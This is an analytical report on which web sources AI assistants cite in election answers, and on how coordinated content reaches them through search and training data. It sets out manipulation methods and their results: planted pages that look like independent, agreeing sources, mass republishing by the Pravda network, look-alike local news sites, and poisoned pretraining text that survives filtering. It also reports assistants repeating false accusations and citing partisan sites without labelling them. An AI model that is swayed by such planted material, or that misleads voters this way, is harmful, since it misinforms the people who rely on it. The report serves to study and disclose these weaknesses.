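Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted material. That is reasonable for Claude, which drew mostly on media and other organisations for its answers about the Republicans, but less convincing for GPT-5. About a third of GPT-5's citations on the Republicans were to party-owned and medium-barrier sites, and hardly any were to low-barrier sites, so roughly two-thirds must have been to government, academic or rival-party sites. A party in power announces much of its policy on government websites, which Mochizuki and Noguchi class as high barrier, so GPT-5's sources on the Republicans may have been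 no easier to tamper with.

The American comparison also includes only one ruling party. Three of the four opposition parties (the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party) are small, and if few other publishers describe their platforms, their own sites will get more of the citations. Japan is a better test because it has two ruling parties and six opposition parties of various sizes. The association between being in power and the mix of sources was weaker there, with a Cramér's V of 0.161, compared with 0.361 in the United States (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

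The mix of barrier groups stayed nearly the same whether the researchers told the assistants that the user was uninformed and neutral, well informed and progressive, or well informed and conservative. Cramér's V for the user profile was about 0.02 in both countries, compared with 0.328 in the United States and 0.250 in Japan for the choice of assistant. Reassuringly, neither conservatives nor progressives got more easily manipulated sources than the other group. But an assistant could send conservatives to Fox News and progressives to MSNBC without changing these figures, since both are medium-barrier sources. A short profile may also have less effect than months of remembered conversations.

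### A few outlets, mostly from the centre and left

News citations in Yang's data are concentrated in a small number of outlets, especially for OpenAI's models. Twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top twenty received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's.

Across websites of all kinds, however, Zhang and colleagues found that assistants spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google and Bing spread their results. Both findings can be true, because an assistant can rely on a handful of news agencies and still cite thousands of obscure sites once or twice. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found this pattern in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This pattern creates two risks. A mistake by a heavily cited source can reach many answers, and no rater is likely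 to have examined the rarely cited sites.

Yang measured outlets' political leaning with scores based on which links were shared by Twitter users who had been matched to their voter registrations. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% (OpenAI) and 1.2% (Perplexity) of news citations. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% from OpenAI, 23.6% from Perplexity and 26.3% from Google. Nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets.

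The labels are rough. The *New York Times* and CNN count as centrist, while *Le Monde*, *The Hindu* and the Chinese portal Sina count as left-leaning because the Americans who share their links are mostly registered Democrats. A different dividing line would change the left-leaning share, but right-leaning outlets would probably still be scarce.

Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Zhang and colleagues found that the average cited site was left of centre for all six assistants and for ordinary Google and Bing searches, so some of the assistants' lean may come from the search results they start with. Gemini stood out for citing far-left sites, which made up 6.4% of its rated citations.

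### State-controlled media and AI-written pages

Two reports from 2026 found that assistants often cite media with ties to governments. Forum AI, an evaluation company, put more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), ChatGPT cited state-owned media 51% of the time and Grok 44%. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

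The other report, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Iran and other US adversaries. In October and November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each with "Cite your sources." State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses.

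FDD's experts classified the outlets by hand, based on whether each was editorially independent of a government. They left out the BBC, which is publicly funded but independent, and included Al Jazeera because of its Qatari state funding, its ties to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source in the study, with 228 citations, so the 57% depends heavily on including it. The expert ratings that Yang used place Al Jazeera among high-quality outlets. The two labels are compatible, since an outlet may report accurately on most subjects and still follow its owner's line on a few.

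Some of FDD's other examples do not depend on that argument. The Russian state news agency TASS and the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian government-controlled stories, appeared in the citations for 20% of neutrally worded questions about Ukraine. When asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

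NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a broader, less worrying comparison with search. Reporters working with NewsGuard asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rates as ordinary search results.

AI-written pages are a newer concern. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants. They checked the cited pages with Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, which flagged about 16% of them. Only 257 of the questions were political, and the flagged share was highest for questions about the environment. Detectors make mistakes, and a page written with AI can be accurate, but AI makes it easy to fill a data void.

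### From citations to answers

An answer can cite left-leaning or state-aligned sources without leaning the same way. If an assistant cites a left-wing magazine for the date of Dana Keller's budget vote, the magazine's politics have no bearing on the date. An assistant can also cite a government's news agency to report what that government claims, or to explain why the claim is false. An audit that only counts outlets' political labels does not distinguish between these uses.

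FDD reports that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. When its researchers asked which areas of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT answered that more than 50% of the territory was under some form of Israeli control, but one headline it cited gave 70% and another 81%. FDD considers this mismatch dangerous because readers who follow the links will find more extreme material. However, the figures differ partly because the sources counted different things. The 70% refers to "no-go zones", and the 81% includes areas under displacement orders.

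In NPR's test, the chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time, even though some of their citations led to state media. But state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to reject the story. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the story may have had so little reliable coverage that Claude found mostly bad sources.

An answer with good citations can still be wrong or slanted. According to The Star, Forum AI said that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. An assistant can also write a slanted answer from a balanced set of pages by giving one side more space, so researchers have to read the answers themselves to find out whether they lean.

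### Why assistants cite these pages

At least five things affect which pages an assistant cites, and outsiders can seldom observe them separately. Yang notes this limitation in his own data, which contain only the finished answers.

The sources an assistant cites depend first on its search queries. "Keller voting record health care" and "Keller cuts rural hospital funding" will return different pages, and the second is more likely to find her opponents' material. Zhang and colleagues found that Google Search, Google's AI Mode and Gemini drew on substantially different sites, although Google runs all three. They suspect that much of the difference arises because the assistants break a question into several smaller searches.

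The search engine then ranks the results. When a site appeared both in an assistant's citations and in ordinary search results, it ranked first on Bing 23% of the time and first on Google 15%. If rank made no difference, each of ten positions would hold about 10% of these sites. So a high rank helps, but this applies only to the minority of sites that appeared in both.

Mochizuki and Noguchi tried to separate the effect of the search results from that of the model's own preferences. AI companies do not fully disclose which search engines their assistants use, so they compared the assistants' citations with the top ten results from Brave, a smaller search engine. In the American tests, the share of party-owned sources in Claude's and Gemini's citations differed from the share in Brave's results by about 12 or 13 percentage points on average. For GPT-5, the difference was 30 to 40 points. The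 researchers conclude that the search step matters more than the model's choice among the results.

That conclusion fits Claude and Gemini better than GPT-5. FDD reports that Claude searches with Brave, which may be one reason its citations resemble Brave's results. A comparison with Brave cannot show whether GPT-5 strongly favors party websites or whether its search engine returned more of them than Brave did.

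Zhang and colleagues found that the pages assistants cited were somewhat easier to read than those in search results, and that the sites only assistants cited tended to have less traffic and more outgoing links. These differences could arise in the search step as easily as in the model. Publishers use findings like these for generative engine optimisation, which means writing or arranging web content so that assistants are more likely to cite it. FDD credits such optimisation for Al Jazeera's success in being cited, partly because assistants cited the outlet even for questions with a pro-Israel slant. But Al Jazeera also has more than a million free articles online, which could explain the same result.

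Publishers also affect what assistants cite, because they decide which crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to admit. A site can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. Some crawlers collect text for training and others fetch pages to answer a user's question, so a publisher can refuse one kind and admit the other. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching pages for answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation. Together, these decisions leave assistants with a worse set of pages to choose from, though each newspaper may have good reasons to protect its work.

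FDD argues that assistants cite so much state media mainly because other outlets block crawlers or use paywalls, while state media is usually free and open to crawlers. This is plausible, but FDD did not test it, and NPR's comparison is some evidence against it. Newspapers that block AI crawlers generally still admit search engines' crawlers, so if blocking were the main cause, assistants should cite state media noticeably more often than search engines list it. NPR found largely similar rates. A better test would compare how often assistants cite a publisher before and after it changes its crawler policy.

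Licensing deals could work in the opposite direction by giving an assistant permission to use a publisher's articles. In Yang's list of the outlets that OpenAI cited most, the seven after Reuters were AP, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *El País*, the Spanish sports paper *AS* and *The Atlantic*. All seven belonged to organisations that had announced agreements with OpenAI by then, and together they received about 36% of its news citations. Only AP also made the top twenty for Google or Perplexity. The *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, was missing from OpenAI's top twenty but fifth on Perplexity's. The deals probably had some effect, but this isn't proof, since OpenAI may have sought deals with the outlets it already found most useful.

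The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) argues that licensing articles has not made retrieval more accurate. Its evidence is a test in which ChatGPT's search failed completely 57% of the time on a set of articles that included some from licensed publishers. Because that figure covers the whole set, it doesn't show whether ChatGPT did better on the licensed articles than on the others.

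### The Washington Post's county test

The *Washington Post*'s voter-guide test in October 2026 shows how errors on small websites end up in assistants' answers. Reporters Schaul and Duncan tested six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's AI Mode. They collected more than 3,000 guides, and the United States has roughly 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one assistant. Comparisons between assistants would then rest on different sets of counties.

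Nearly half of the guides named no congressional district, and about 11% named a wrong one. Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made this error least often, mainly because they usually didn't name a district. A voter who gets no district has to look it up, while one who gets the wrong district may study candidates who aren't on their ballot.

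Some guides listed races that did not exist. ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a 2026 US Senate election that the state was not holding, and Alexa listed Senator Chuck Schumer's New York seat as up for election. Senate seats come up every six years on a fixed schedule, so fast-moving news does not explain these mistakes. Most guides included a warning or a link to an official lookup tool, but often below hundreds of words of confident and partly wrong information.

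Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. A former executive at Rumble, whose platform powers President Trump's Truth Social, runs the Ballot Brief, one of the sites that the assistants cited most. The mistake about Burke County that ChatGPT repeated came from a small site, myvotega.com, without any outsider planting it. Both sites would count as low-barrier sources by the standards of the content-injection barrier, because their owners can publish on them without anyone else's approval.

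After the *Post* contacted OpenAI and Amazon, the companies appeared to change how ChatGPT and Alexa respond to requests for voter guides, so repeating the test later could have produced different results.

Amazon names Ballotpedia, a long-established online encyclopedia of American elections, as one of the credible sources Alexa is meant to use. If a site like Ballotpedia blocked AI crawlers, an assistant looking up the candidates in a small race would find fewer good pages and be more likely to cite a newer site that nobody has vetted.

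The official data that ChatGPT gets from Democracy Works does not replace such sites. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the data covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other election requirements. The *Post* had asked for races and candidates, and for those an assistant still had to find a reliable page on the open web.

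## How coordinated content reaches answers through web search

Anyone who wants to influence what an assistant writes about a little-known candidate can publish a page and hope that its search finds it. The retrieval and generation conditions that Mochizuki and Noguchi describe both apply to such a page. The chance that it affects an answer is therefore a product of two chances:

*P*(page affects answer) = *P*(assistant retrieves it) × *P*(model uses it, once retrieved)

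In a data void, where little has been published on a subject, a new page is more likely to rank high in search results and less likely to be contradicted by the other results. If forty newspapers have covered Dana Keller's hospital vote, a new page about it has to outrank most of them, and the model will probably read it alongside accounts that contradict it. But if the only coverage is two paragraphs in a county weekly, the new page can easily reach the top results, where it may be the most detailed account the model sees.

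### One page that nobody contradicts

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested this in 2026 with a harmless lie. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he ranked technology journalists by their results in a South Dakota hot-dog-eating contest he had invented, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were presenting his ranking as fact.

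Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because, according to Google's data, almost nobody searched for it. Germain also made up several traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described them as real people. No web page will contradict a story about invented people until somebody notices the story and debunks it.

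A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article claiming the hot-dog title for herself, but the assistant she tried to fool still named Germain. He suspects that more pages carried his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article about the test, which said the claim was false. If he is right, a correction can help a false claim stay in search results, though one failed attempt is weak evidence.

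The test provides little evidence about questions on presidential candidates, who are covered by thousands of competing pages. It is more relevant to questions about a county commissioner or a rumour that is only hours old.

### When several sources agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models handle planted pages in their search results. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions that called for a product or service recommendation, divided equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched through a program that mostly returned saved Google results. In the manipulated runs, the researchers replaced or altered one to three of the ten results to promote a particular brand. Each model faced every question seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation, for 308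 cases per model. The manipulation succeeded if the final answer recommended the brand.

Three of the six kinds put the claim in hidden parts of a page or in the short summary a search engine shows under a link. Their average success rates were between 0.3% and 2.4%. The other three gave the model what looked like ordinary evidence and worked far more often. The table shows how often some of the models recommended the planted brand.

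| Model | One page with false authority | Several pages that agree | Pages that cite one another | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
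| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The choice of model mattered more than the subject or the kind of manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, recommended the planted brand in about one in eight cases.

The researchers then varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two apparently different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results. So the model gave extra weight to sources that looked separate rather than simply counting pages, which is the same weakness that campaigns can exploit in Knowledge-Based Trust.

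Manipulation could also shift an answer without getting the brand recommended. In 15% of the cases where pages that cited one another failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably towards the brand compared with the model's answer to clean search results.

Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, which a real campaign can't do, so these percentages don't estimate how often manipulation succeeds on the real web. They didn't ask about politics, though they think the same mechanism plausibly extends to questions of opinion. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, judged whether each answer recommended the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its verdicts in a sample.

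A smaller test suggests that a model's resistance depends on its prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never recommended a planted brand, recommended the invented add-on in all ten scenarios. The researchers think that GPT models rely heavily on prior knowledge because they search so little. If so, that knowledge might protect them on well-known products but not on new ones, and a first-time candidate for the state legislature is more like a new product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented add-ons, but even with clean search results it denied in eight of ten scenarios that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate.

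### Mass republishing

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a Moscow-based group of websites that pose as news outlets. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers, and government agencies and officials. By 2026 the network had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to the Italian news site Decode39.

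In one example from Decode39, a Russian influence operation invented a Human Rights Watch report claiming that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven sites in the Pravda network then amplified the story. In March 2026, Ukrainian officials put deaths during illegal crossings at 70 for all of the country's borders.

Republishing on this scale mainly makes the content more likely to be retrieved. Hardly any reliable pages mention the invented report, so each copy adds another page that can match a question about it. The security publication Lawfare calls a similar case, about a nonexistent Danish F-16 pilot, a textbook example of a data void. In FDD's tests, assistants did cite the network.

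Eleven copies may also make the claim more convincing to the model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the copies would add little if they plainly came from the same source, and more if they seemed to come from separate newsrooms. In a large network, some copies could get the claim into the search results and others could make it look corroborated.

Lawfare interprets the volume of articles as an effort to dominate search engines and influence AI models rather than to reach human readers. That would explain why the network publishes far more than anyone could read. But this is an inference about motive, and the operation might publish 10,000 articles a day simply because automation makes it cheap to do so.

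### Look-alike local news

Political groups in the United States were running look-alike news sites well before chatbots could search the web. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found nearly 1,300 websites in one network, Metric Media. Columbia Journalism Review traced payments to it from organisations tied to conservative megadonors, including the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein and the investor Peter Thiel. On the other side, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed local sports with political stories slanted toward Democrats. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) described the practice as increasingly popular across the political spectrum.

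In October 2026 NPR found that ChatGPT was using a newer network of websites in its answers. The sites were of unknown origin and targeted important US House races (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes NPR's investigation in detail. The digital security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 related websites. Ten presented themselves as local news, and each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each of the ten candidates published opinion articles urging people to vote for them.

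One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running in Michigan's 4th district. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, called his plan the most detailed any candidate had published, and cited the Beacon. His plan may well be the most detailed, but a site with 16 articles about him and none about his opponents makes it look detailed by comparison, even if every article is accurate.

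NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates covered by one of the network's sites, ChatGPT cited that site every time, as one would expect in races that get little other coverage. NPR asked each question only once, and answers can change from one attempt to the next. It was also looking for this particular network, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT cites look-alike sites in general.

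Nobody has publicly identified the operator. All 37 sites went up on September 15, and all but one were registered within eight minutes, which points to a single operator. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's House candidates, denied involvement. So did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the network promoted. McCann and three Democratic political committees did not respond to NPR. The sites clearly favoured Democrats, but that does not prove that a candidate or party organisation paid for them.

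Gemini did not cite the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google's first page of results and its AI Overviews didn't show the sites either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, Gemini models were among the easiest to persuade and GPT-5.4-mini was among the hardest. A likely explanation is that Google keeps such pages out at the search stage. A site from the network had ranked above Ballotpedia on Google in early October, and Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. ChatGPT's search let the pages through, so its users depended on what the model did with them. This isn't certain, because citing a page is different from endorsing it and the tests may have involved different model versions.

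Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a September 2026 audit in which NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning look-alike sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site. Only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer's text.

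| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would make the gap between Claude and Gemini only two answers. NewsGuard built its prompts around sites it already knew, so the rates for ordinary election questions are probably lower. The missing disclosure is more striking than the rates, because a voter needs to know that a site is partisan even when an assistant has good reasons to cite it. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

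Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the difference may mean that a network can gain citations by publishing more. It doesn't show that the chatbots favoured one side.

The names of two of the sites in Alaska reveal little about who is behind them. The Juneau Independent, a local newspaper, reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. Both sites covered the state's US Senate race. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

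Some campaigns try to place stories in real news outlets instead of imitating them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A researcher at Clemson University said that legitimate outlets had published some of them. Those stories had got past editors at real outlets, so a list of look-alike sites would not catch them.

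### One fake video, one day

A campaign does not need a network if it acts before reliable sources have published anything. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted on X showed a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as probably AI-generated and the accusation as false. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published on October 21, reported that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video.

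The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar false accusation against the Democratic governor Tim Walz during the previous election.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim. Someone had accused him, so answering "yes" would be literally true but would mislead the voter unless the assistant added that the accuser appeared to be fake.

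The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A reader who checked the links would have found no support for the claim and no way to trace its source. The claim may have come from social media posts about the video that Google's system read but did not cite, or the model may have built its answer around the accusation in the question.

The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting AI models or benefited from them by accident. If the video was made for X, a company whose defences look only for pages designed to attract assistants would miss it.

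### Where promotion becomes manipulation

Many campaigns now openly try to influence chatbots. Generative engine optimisation, which political consultants often call answer engine optimisation, adapts the older practice of designing pages to rank well in search engines. Much of it is ordinary good publishing. Campaigns & Elections' *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant* advises candidates to put their positions on plain web pages, date their press releases and answer policy questions in clear language, all of which also helps human readers.

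The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that chatbots had little information about Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature. He used CampSight, a tool that reports on a candidate's presence in AI answers, from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund. He then published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. Before he did so, a chatbot asked whom to support recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Afterwards it favoured Lloyd.

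Lloyd's actions are hard to object to. A candidate is the best source for his own positions, he published them under his own name, and the earlier answer had left out his focus on small businesses. The result is still troubling, because nothing about either candidate had changed except a website. Most of the fault seems to lie with the assistant for turning a candidate's description of himself into a recommendation. If it had reported only what each candidate promised, better information about Lloyd would clearly have improved the answer.

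To distinguish Lloyd's website from the other cases, it helps to ask whether readers can tell who is behind the material, whether it is true, and whether voices that appear separate really are.

| Material | Who is behind it | Truthfulness | Independence of the voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's website | Stated openly | No reported falsehoods | One voice, presented as one |
| The 37 sites found by VisionHeight | Hidden and still unidentified | Slanted, though most link to sources such as voting records | Probably one operator |
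| Pravda network | Sites pose as ordinary news outlets | Includes false claims | Many sites repeat the same sources |
| Talarico video | Hidden; researchers link it to Storm-1516 | False | A fake witness |
| Germain's ranking | Published on his own website | False | One voice, presented as one |

Truthfulness can't be the only test, because the invented Tri-County Ledger would pass it even though a campaign secretly pays for it. Disclosure is also not enough on its own, since Germain posted false content on his own website. Independence deserves particular attention with AI assistants, because agreement between apparently separate sources strongly influenced Gemini 3 Flash in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

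Coordination by itself is normal in politics, since parties have always wanted their candidates to repeat the same message. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that models reproduce a party's argument more coherently when campaign material, official records and news coverage all frame it the same way. Voters can allow for coordination when they know that the speakers belong to one party, but speakers who pose as a Kalamazoo newspaper hide that from them.

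An assistant's answer removes most of the clues that a look-alike site is campaign material. The voter sees a sentence about McCann's plan and a link to something called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Someone who visited one of the sites might recognise it as campaign material within a minute, since NPR noted that most of the 37 are openly partisan. That is a reasonable defence of the sites, as is the long history of disguised advertising, which Patrick Warren of Clemson University pointed out to NPR. Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns may reasonably optimise their message for chatbots, but that pretending to be a news outlet is deceptive. She thought the operators should disclose their funding, or at least show that the sites belong to a linked effort.

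Some common advice falls between Lloyd's website and the hidden network. CampSight suggested that Lloyd post threads on Reddit so that chatbots would pick them up. This would be promotion if he signed the threads as a candidate, but if he used an account posing as an ordinary voter, the same text would falsely look like an independent opinion. Wikipedia raises a similar problem because its readers expect disinterested editors. In a test that the New York Times describes, Caucus AI found that new Wikipedia content reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, so a campaign's edit could affect answers before another editor had looked at it.

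Search companies define spam partly by its purpose. Google's definition covers techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, including attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Google added the wording about AI in May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company considers this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Another rule, which PPC Land quotes, forbids producing many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users."

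Purpose is hard for outsiders to judge. Lloyd also changed his website to change what chatbots wrote, so the first rule, read strictly, might cover him. The second rule fits the Pravda network much better than it fits him, because it also depends on scale and usefulness to readers. Outsiders can sometimes show that one operator controls several websites without knowing the operator's motives or even name, as they did when they found that somebody had registered 36 supposedly separate websites within eight minutes.

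## How coordinated content reaches training data

A campaign's pages can also influence an assistant if a developer trains the model on them. Most web pages never reach the training data, and repeated propaganda is more likely to be excluded at some steps of the selection process than at others.

### From web page to training text

Developers start by collecting pages with crawlers. Some run their own, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that anyone can download. *The Atlantic* reported that the archive had supplied training text to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl's crawler fetched 2.29 billion pages in two weeks of November 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*).

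When publishers disallow AI crawlers, it affects training as well as search. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

A program then extracts the text of each page, and a series of filters removes some pages. Simple rules reject pages that are very short or repetitive, or whose address is on a blocklist. Other filters check which language a page is in and estimate the quality of the writing, for example by how much it resembles Wikipedia. None of them checks whether a page is true. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) argues that false claims in ordinary English would probably get past most filters.

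The filters still stop a lot of planted text, because they reject most pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. They used the open-source tools behind Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 72% of the added passages survived text extraction, but the filters then kept only 5.5% of the pages carrying them. The filters kept only slightly more of the similar pages without planted text, 7.2%, so they were not picking out the planted text.

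Removing duplicates is the step most likely to stop a network that republishes the same articles. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which cut the number of documents by 66%, to 12.7 billion. The second looked for near-copies, and the third looked for standard passages that recur across many pages. After these two passes, 9.7 billion documents remained.

To find near-copies, developers usually compare short sequences of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

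*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

When two sites publish the same article under different headlines, *J* is close to 1 and the program deletes one copy. A reworded or translated version shares few sequences with the original, so the program usually keeps both. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning but different wording easily get past this check, sometimes in groups of hundreds of thousands. Its pipeline adds a pass that compares documents by meaning.

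Some developers restore some of the repetition after removing duplicates because it improves the model. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training set, records how many copies each document had, so that developers can repeat widely copied ones. It cites an earlier scheme that repeats a document five times if it had between 5 and 100 duplicates. Under that rule, an article that eleven Pravda sites ran word for word would count five times instead of once. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese dataset, caps the weight of very large groups of duplicates because they suggest spam, but a group of eleven might well be too small for the cap to apply.

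Developers may also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted false beliefs survived rewriting. The model then trains on the text that remains. Next, developers train it on example conversations to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. This step, called instruction tuning, can weaken what the model learned earlier.

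### The Common Crawl audit

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline* in April 2026. The study looked for real propaganda in both training data and a trained model. Researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations and from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. They then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction tuning, had memorised any of the text. They gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

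| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not testable, since most pages are newer than the model's data |
| RT article with a false story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A Doppelganger site, Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
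| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | No |
| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary, linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The Pravda site's presence grew very fast, but 40,000 pages is less than 0.002% of the November 2025 crawl alone. Its share could be far higher within a data void. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly skew" future answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could only predict this because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages.

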